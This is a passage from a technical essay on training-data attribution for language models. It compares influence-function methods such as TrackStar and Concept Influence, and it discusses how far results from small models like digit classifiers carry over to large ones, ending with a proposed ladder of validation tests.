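Sindlinger and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring larger differences in probability before counting a pair as learned or not learned. In nearly every case, the top ten still contained more sentences with the property for learned pairs than for the others, although the gap was small for reflexive pronouns and questions. Researchers could check this more directly by training a second full model on the same sentences in another order and leaving out pairs on which the two full models disagree. Training a second model takes little compute for digits, but here it requires another pretraining run, and reproducing the published experiments already takes about 730 GPU-hours.

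### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

Paired sentences remove wording from the query by subtraction. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid the problem by no longer using the loss on a particular sentence. They start with a vector $v$ in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as being "evil". If $a(x_q)$ is the activation for a test input at the chosen layer, then $f_v(x_q)=v\cdot a(x_q)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. With the sign chosen so that higher means more support, the score is

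$$s_v(z_m,x_q)=-\nabla f_v(x_q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m).$$

This is the ordinary influence function with the trait's activation in place of the query loss. It has a minus sign because training lowers the loss, whereas a supporting example should raise the activation.

Kowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice, padded out with remarks about identity verification and privacy law. They grouped the training examples by topic. The most influential topics included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences under ordinary influence functions, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. This is only one query, and the second list may look better simply because it is what people expect.

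The retraining results are more persuasive. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half harmful or faulty ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and used another language model to rate how "evil" the answers were. Removing the top examples lowered this rating, and training only on them raised it. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

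However, these datasets have no planted wording or style that a good method should ignore. Concept Influence also uses a vector that represents the same trait the judge rates, while the ordinary influence function starts from the words of a particular answer. Its better result may come from ignoring style, from describing the trait more precisely, or from both. The formula also does not completely remove the effect of wording, because the gradient of $f_v$ still depends on the test input. Queries that share a template can therefore share a large part of their gradients.

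Scores that need much less compute often did nearly as well. The simplest takes the dot product of $v$ with the training example's activation and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It sometimes failed completely on a dataset of faulty mathematical solutions, which look nothing like evil behaviour, but it did best of all on a real collection of assistant conversations. There, training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on everything, 67, and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

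### Planting a style

To test whether a method ignores style, the experimenter has to vary style and content separately. Bergson, an attribution library from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, includes an example. The developer davidoj (2026), in *Preconditioner/loss comparison for removing unwanted signals*, described the aim as comparing methods for attributing "semantic" but not "style" information. EleutherAI's *Experiment Walkthroughs* explains that we often want to know how a model learned a text's content, not its style. The example uses Qwen3-8B-Base to reword texts in another style, which plants a nuisance with a known answer because the content should stay the same.

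In this design, content replaces the digit and style replaces the random sign. A good score should rank a text with the query's content in another style above a text with different content in the query's style. A simple calculation shows when whitening can produce this ranking. Suppose each gradient has a content part of length 1 and a style part of length 2, and different contents and styles point in unrelated directions. There are 100 equally common contents, and all queries share one style. The table ignores correlations between the directions.

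| Training texts in the queries' style | Correction | Same content, other style | Other content, same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share | None | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | Whitening with training texts | 100 | 2 |
| 1% | Whitening with training texts | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | Whitening with a mixture, 90% from queries | 100 | 1.1 |

Without a correction, texts that match the queries' style score higher than texts that match their content. If half the training texts are in the queries' style, whitening with training statistics works very well, because the style direction is common and each content is rare. If only 1% are in that style, the style is as rare as the content, and the same whitening gives both kinds of text the same score. Using the queries' own gradients for the correction breaks the tie in favor of content, because every query has the style.

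An uneven mix of styles is therefore a much better test of TrackStar's mixed matrix than an even one, which ordinary whitening already handles. The mixed matrix also needs queries with varied content. If there is only one query, its content is as common among the queries as its style, so the two texts stay tied.

### A shared format is not private noise

The random numbers appended to each digit raise some scores and lower others, so their effect averages out over many queries. With 50 inputs at $s=2$, averaging a training image's scores over 100 queries, each with its own random numbers, cuts the standard deviation of the noise term from 28 to 2.8. The effect of a shared query format doesn't average out, because the format adds the same amount to a training text's score for every query. A thousand queries written from one template can therefore give stable rankings that mostly reflect the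 template.

Dividing each gradient entry by its typical size is also less likely to help with text. A language model has no separate inputs for answer format or style, and the gradients from format and style probably spread over many of the same parameters as those from content. The closest test on digits is therefore the one with the shared pattern spread over the whole image.

With language models, the experimenter can also rewrite each query in several unrelated formats and average the scores. This preserves the content part of the score but divides each format's contribution by the number of formats. In the example above, a text that matches only the style has an uncorrected score of 4 with one format, 1 with four and 0.5 with eight, while a text that matches only the content still scores 1. The content match therefore scores higher only with more than four formats, or with fewer if whitening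 has already removed part of the style.

Before removing the format's contribution, it is worth checking that the format is irrelevant. The experimenter can remove some texts that share only the queries' format, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random texts. If removing the same-format texts lowers performance on the queries more, the format has a real influence, and a score that ignores it completely is wrong.

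## What a small-model result can and cannot say about a large model

Most people who test influence scores on digits want to use them on a language model with several hundred thousand times as many parameters as the MLP. How far a result carries over depends on which of these claims it supports:

1. The code computes the formula correctly.
2. A particular failure can happen, such as two examples scoring high because they share an irrelevant feature.
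3. One method is more accurate than another.
4. The scores are accurate on the large model.

### How far each claim carries

A bug that shows up on an MLP affects every model that runs the same code, so it is worth fixing. But a test that finds no bugs on the MLP checks only the code that both models run. An MLP has no attention layers and no padding, so a test on digits could not have caught the padding bug in Qwen3.5.

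A failure on digits proves that the weakness exists, but it matters in a large model only if that model's gradients contain something like the planted feature. The plain dot product worked with 50 random inputs at $s=1$ and failed at $s=5$, and a language model could resemble either case. A developer can check this without retraining by computing gradients for a few thousand pairs of texts and measuring how much of each dot product comes from the largest 0.1% of entries. If the share is small, the failure on digits is probably not a reason to reject the method.

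Passing a small-model test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass rules out only the planted faults, at the strengths tested. For example, a method that ignores private noise may still rank texts by their template.

A comparison between two methods can carry over from a small model to a large one if the reason for the difference exists in both. Accuracy can't, since an LDS of 0.5 on digits describes one network and one training recipe. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* treats this as a problem of external validity, meaning whether an effect found with one recipe holds for another. No number of small experiments can settle that without a check on a larger model. The paper mentions a case in which results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model. It also cites several cases in which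 such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, which is discouraging for data attribution because it aims to predict what happens when the data changes.

### Where small models predicted large ones

The broadest evidence for transfer comes from Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, such as books, scientific papers and text selected for a particular task. They tested whether a small model's loss after training on each set predicts the large model's loss. One small model had 57 million parameters and took 175 times less compute to train than the largest. A straight line fitted to its loss explained 99% of the variation in the large model's loss on ordinary web text and 65% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Small models' losses often helped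 predict the large model's loss even on tests where the small models answered no better than chance.

The SQuAD figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten training sets. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, with a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.95. Replacing one whole corpus with another is also a much larger change than removing one document, so the high correlations provide little evidence about the influence of single examples.

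Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores more directly on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on narrow networks and used them to predict the outputs of the widest network after retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the networks were smaller still. The small drop could mean that data affects small and large networks similarly, or that the scores predict so little to begin with that the LDS has little room to fall. A method with an LDS of 0.9 on its own model might lose far more. Khaddaj and colleagues note that better estimators could behave differently.

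The training recipe can matter as much as the size of the model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 training sets with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model and compared the ranking with that of a carefully tuned model with a billion parameters. At a usual learning rate (the size of each training step), many training sets changed places. With a learning rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95. Their explanation starts from the change in validation loss after one step of size $\eta$ on a dataset:

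$$\Delta L_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,a+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,b.$$

Here $a$ is the dot product of the dataset's gradient with the validation gradient, and $b$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the dataset's gradient. Suppose dataset A has $a=1$ and $b=4$, while dataset B has $a=0.8$ and $b=1$. At $\eta=0.05$, A lowers the loss by 0.045 and B by 0.039. At $\eta=0.2$, the order reverses, with A lowering the loss by 0.12 and B by 0.14.

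Training the small model with a tiny learning rate may help a developer choose a training set, but it makes a test of influence scores too easy. Most scores are linear approximations, which are most accurate when the training steps are small. If the target model was trained with large steps, the small model should be too.

### A comparison that held on four models

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026) contains the best example of a method comparison that carried over from small models to large ones. It examines scores that trace an example's effect from the training step that used it to the end of training. Existing versions assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most language models train with AdamW, a variant of Adam that keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example therefore also changes later steps through those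 averages. The paper derives a score that includes this effect.

The reference is the change in loss after leaving the example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run exactly. The table gives the rank correlation with this reference at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Score assuming AdamW | Score assuming SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
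| MLP, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6\cdot10^{-6}$ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $5\cdot10^{-7}$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the real optimiser helped in all of these cases and at the learning rates in between. Lower learning rates also helped both scores on every model. But the size of the gain did not carry over. Someone who had tested only the MLP at the lowest learning rate would have seen an improvement of 10% and might have decided that the optimiser hardly matters. On Llama, the same correction doubled the correlation. The direction was predictable because the error comes from AdamW's update rule, which is the same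 in a small network and a large one. (Both language models had already been through pretraining, so the comparison doesn't cover a full pretraining run.)

### A toy prediction that reappeared in language models

A small model can also suggest what to look for in a large one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that influence can peak or change sign when a network moves from one way of solving a task to another. During a transition, the network may be near solution $U$ with probability $\pi$ and near solution $V$ otherwise. In the Bayesian influence functions they used, this adds a term to the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$:

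$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})\,(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}),$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ near solution $U$. Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.2, and the two loss differences are 2 and −1. When $\pi$ is 0.05, the extra term is about −0.1 and the total is still positive. At $\pi=0.5$, the term is −0.5 and the total is −0.3. An example that helped before the transition therefore appears harmful in the middle of it.

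Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. Training on a dog helped with sparrows while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave similar curves.

Lee and colleagues found that influence between types of tokens in the Pythia language models changed during training much as it had in their toy network. Influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to grow after about 1,000 training steps and peaked around step 30,000. Earlier research had found that the models' mechanism for copying such patterns develops over the same period. Opening and closing brackets first had a positive influence on each other and later a negative one. However, Lee and colleagues checked the toy network by retraining it, whereas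 they checked the language models only with influence scores. The scores behaved similarly in both, but it is still unknown whether the real effects of the data did too.

### Where size changes the answer

A large model may learn from different examples than a small one, so even perfect influence scores for the small model could be wrong for the large one. Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example suggested that influence becomes more abstract with size. Stronger evidence comes from a translation experiment in Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same paper. The researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten English sequences most influential for the original reply influenced the translated versions. Their influence was considerably stronger in larger models. Shared words can't easily explain this,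 because English and Korean texts have almost none in common.

Two later studies found the same kind of change, though not always in the same direction. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked more passages stating the fact near the top for larger and longer-trained models. Sindlinger and colleagues studied reflexive pronouns and found the opposite trend, with fewer sentences containing a reflexive in the top ten for models trained on more text. They suggest that these models learn more from related constructions. A feature that is irrelevant in a small model may therefore matter in a large one, or the reverse. *Validity Threats* adds that researchers can't study a behaviour in models too small to have it.

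Influence functions also did badly on large fine-tuned models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of harmless and harmful instructions. For each harmful answer, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was also harmful. When harmful examples made up half the data, three gradient-based methods succeeded 83% to 95% of the time. When they made up 8%, the rates fell to 0.1% to 7% on Llama and 10% to 21% on Mistral. A method that compared the models' internal states succeeded at least 96% of the time.

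This test partly measures class agreement, which favours similarity methods over influence methods. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the selected examples, and those chosen by similarity of internal states gave better results on two of three datasets. They attribute the weaker performance of influence methods to the approximation of the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the weak link between changes in parameters and behaviour.

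Their argument about the approximation is only partly convincing. They prove a result meant to show that the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix when the Hessian has few independent directions. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, this is 10 where $h=0$ but only 0.099 where $h=10$. The gradients lie mostly in the curved directions, so a proper inverse should still change the ranking. Yet on Mistral, LiSSA and the plain dot product had the same accuracy for all three mixtures of harmful and harmless data. Perhaps the damping was too strong, or the solver stopped too early. A logistic regression with an exact inverse would show which, so testing on a very small model might have revealed part of this failure at 7 billion parameters.

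### An effect that disappeared before training ended

In *Learned, Then Lost* (August 2026), Speck and Shepard measured the effect of a single example during pretraining. They trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds. In 24 of the runs, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch at step 200 with a text that contained a 194-token passage. The passage was about a person who appears in the corpus, was about an invented person, or consisted of random characters. Runs with the same seed were identical up to that step, and training was deterministic afterwards, so any later difference between them came from the replaced text.

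Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. The difference appeared in all eight seeds and was about 0.04 in loss per token, so the model gave each token roughly 4% more probability. Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it at step 9,536, the end of training. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of the original size for the passage about the invented person. It would not have done so for the other passage, because the smallest effect it could reliably detect there was 0.08, about twice the original.

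The final estimate for the invented person was 0.0095. If that were the true effect, detecting it reliably would take about 55 seeds instead of eight. At 9.8 hours per run, measuring the effect of this one passage would require nearly 1,100 hours of training for the 110 models with and without it.

Changing the random seed affected the final models far more than inserting the text did. Speck and Shepard compared pairs of models by blending their weights in varying proportions and measuring how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. The rise was 0.15 for models with and without the inserted text, but 4.9 for models with different seeds. Yet the inserted text moved the weights 44% as far as a change of seed did, so the size of a parameter change is a poor measure of influence.

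Speck and Shepard tested one model size and inserted the text only once, very early in training. Repeated examples and examples near the end may well have a lasting effect. An MLP that sees every digit 50 times can therefore have clear leave-one-out effects that don't occur in one-pass pretraining. On a large model, it is more practical to remove groups of documents or resume training from a late checkpoint than to measure the effect of one early document.

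### TrackStar at 8 billion parameters

Chang and colleagues' experiments show which steps of TrackStar help on a large model. For 5,415 facts, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then evaluated the rankings with mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and a tail-patch test. MRR is the average, over all facts, of one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, so a first hit in fourth place counts as 0.25. The tail-patch test measures the average rise in the correct answer's probability after one extra training step on each of the top ten sentences.

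| Score | MRR | Tail-patch | Effect of the added step on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% | – |
| Normalised | 0.266 | 0.65% | Little change with planted noise |
| Divided by $\sqrt V$, normalised | 0.300 | 0.71% | Removed most of the effect of the noise |
| Whitened, normalised | 0.290 | 0.85% | Not run without the division |
| Divided, whitened, normalised | 0.295 | 0.87% | Worse on clean digits |
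| Full TrackStar, with mixed matrix | 0.365 | 0.90% | Recovered part of the loss from whitening |

Normalisation helped most on the language model and hardly at all on the noisy digits, while dividing by $\sqrt V$ did the reverse. At 8 billion parameters, the division added almost nothing once the gradients were whitened, which fits the idea that whitening and the division correct some of the same imbalance. A developer who chose one step using the test in *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* would probably have dropped normalisation, the most useful step on the language model.

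But this doesn't show that model size caused the reversal. Chang and colleagues also used the same 8-billion-parameter model to search C4, the web text used for pretraining. Normalisation raised the tail-patch score there from 0.04% to 1.95%, a much larger gain than on the Wikipedia sentences. C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long, which gives some of them very large gradients. The benefit of normalisation therefore depends on the nuisance in the data, even when the model stays the same. Normalisation might well have helped on the digits too if their gradient sizes had varied widely.

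It is a little surprising that normalisation improves the tail-patch score, because it penalises examples that change the model a lot in general, and those might also change the probability of the answer. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise. The full method also scored 2.11% on C4, compared with 0.83% for BM25, and it still beat BM25 on Wikipedia with two other sets of question templates. The test supports TrackStar as a way to find examples that change the finished model. It doesn't measure how the model would have turned out if those examples had been left out of pretraining, and it ignores influential examples outside the top ten.

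The number of candidates matters as well as the size of the model. When Chang and colleagues gave their version of TRAK only 300 distractors per fact, as earlier work had done, it reached an MRR of 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences, the MRR fell to 0.001. A good pairwise result can hide this problem. If a relevant sentence beats a random one 99.9% of the time, an average of 0.3 distractors out of 300 would rank above it, but about 19,600 out of 19.6 million would. The win rates on digits were measured on a few hundred or a thousand pairs, so they can't rule out such a failure.

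### What the small model lacks

**One pass over the data.** Large models see most texts once or a few times, while small networks usually see every image many times. *Validity Threats* describes how the difference has misled research on privacy. Researchers often fine-tune a model on private data for several passes to estimate how much a pretrained model would reveal, and this overestimates the leakage because repetition increases memorisation. An influence test can go wrong in the same way. Training the MLP for a single pass is easy, so it makes sense to run the experiment both ways. (Even the 8-billion-parameter model saw C4 twice.)

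An MNIST image has one label, but a passage of text has hundreds of tokens whose gradients add up. When Chang and colleagues applied TRAK's confidence weight to each token instead of the whole passage, its mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.001 to 0.122. The two versions are identical when each image has a single label, so a test on MNIST can't reveal the problem. Joining several digits into a strip, giving each digit its own label and adding up the losses would imitate text more closely. Strips of different lengths would also test normalisation.

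Transformers have a few internal dimensions, called outlier dimensions, with much larger values than the rest. The strong random inputs in the digit experiment are similar in scale but may not share their role, because random inputs contain no information about the digit, while a language model may use its outlier dimensions. To test this case, the experimenter can multiply a few informative pixels by ten. A good correction should reduce how much these pixels dominate the score, while the score still reflects the model's real use of them.

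Large text collections contain many near-duplicate passages, and the effect of removing a group of them is not simply the sum of their individual effects. To test how a method handles this, an experimenter can plant copies of some images with small shifts, then compare the summed influence scores with the effect of removing one copy, five copies and the whole group. Duplicates can also change which training recipe works best. Wang and colleagues compared a dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version and found that a small increase in the learning rate reversed which one gave the better model.

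An assistant usually goes through pretraining and then one or more rounds of fine-tuning. The influence function treats all examples as part of one loss, which doesn't match this staged training. Anthropic's 2023 work covered only pretrained models and named fine-tuning as the next step. In a small digit-classification experiment, the experimenter can train an MLP on one set of images, continue on another with different labels, and trace a final error back to the first set. The reference retraining has to repeat both stages, because removing an example from the first may matter more or less after the second.

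### A ladder of tests

Adding all of these features to one experiment would make any failure hard to explain. It is better to start with a model where the correct answer is known almost exactly, and move to a larger one only after the method passes there. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

For logistic regression, you can remove about 200 images one at a time, retrain fully after each removal, and compare the changes in loss with the exact inverse-Hessian scores. There should be many more images than inputs, so that high leverage doesn't distort the comparison. You can then compare every approximate solver with the exact inverse. A correlation with retraining below about 0.95 suggests a bug, as do predicted changes that are all too large or too small by the same factor. Either is a reason to stop. Another is a solver that should correct for curvature but gives a ranking closer to the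 plain dot product than to the exact scores.

The MLP tests should use the target's optimiser at three learning rates, with one pass over the data and with many. They should measure the LDS relative to its ceiling on noisy networks and their clean twins, and use group removal to measure how strongly the nuisance affects the scores. A method should be dropped if it predicts retraining no better than the gradient cosine, which is simpler, or if it greatly exaggerates a nuisance that also appears in the target's gradients. If the ranking of two methods changes with the learning rate, there is no basis yet for choosing between them.

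The small-transformer experiment uses two model sizes, for example 10 and 100 million parameters, each trained in one pass over text with planted facts, near-duplicates and passages of different lengths. It removes groups of documents rather than single ones, and uses several seeds. It also searches increasingly large pools of candidates, because a method can do well among 300 texts and fail among millions. The experiment stops if the better method at the smaller size becomes the worse one at the larger size, or if the planted documents fall in the ranking in proportion to the pool's size. Two sizes can't establish a trend, but a reversal between them is a clear reason not to extrapolate further.

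The test on a fine-tuned language model uses a model from the same family as the target. The training data includes invented facts, along with distractors that match the real documents in length and wording, and the model makes only a few passes over it. The test then removes the top-ranked documents, retrains with at least five seeds, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing the same number of random documents or BM25's choices. If removing the influence method's choices lowers accuracy no more than removing BM25's, BM25 is the better option because it needs much less compute. If it lowers accuracy no more than removing random documents, the work is not worth continuing.

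The first spot check on the target model is whether the scores mostly follow passage length, the question's template or a few very large gradient entries. The next is to run the tail-patch test on top-ranked passages, BM25's choices and random passages of the same length. Passages from the middle of the ranking are also worth including, because a useful score should separate those from the top ones. The number of queries needed depends on the noise. If the difference between top-ranked and control passages averages 0.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points across queries, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 440 queries.

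The final checkpoint can't show what a passage did early in training, so it is worth repeating the test from an earlier checkpoint if the developer has kept one. With more compute, the developer can resume training from a saved checkpoint with and without a group of top-ranked documents, and compare the difference with the effect of leaving out a random group. If the top-ranked passages do no better than the controls in either test, the developer should stop there. The list may still help a person search the training data, but the developer shouldn't use it to remove documents or explain the model's behaviour.
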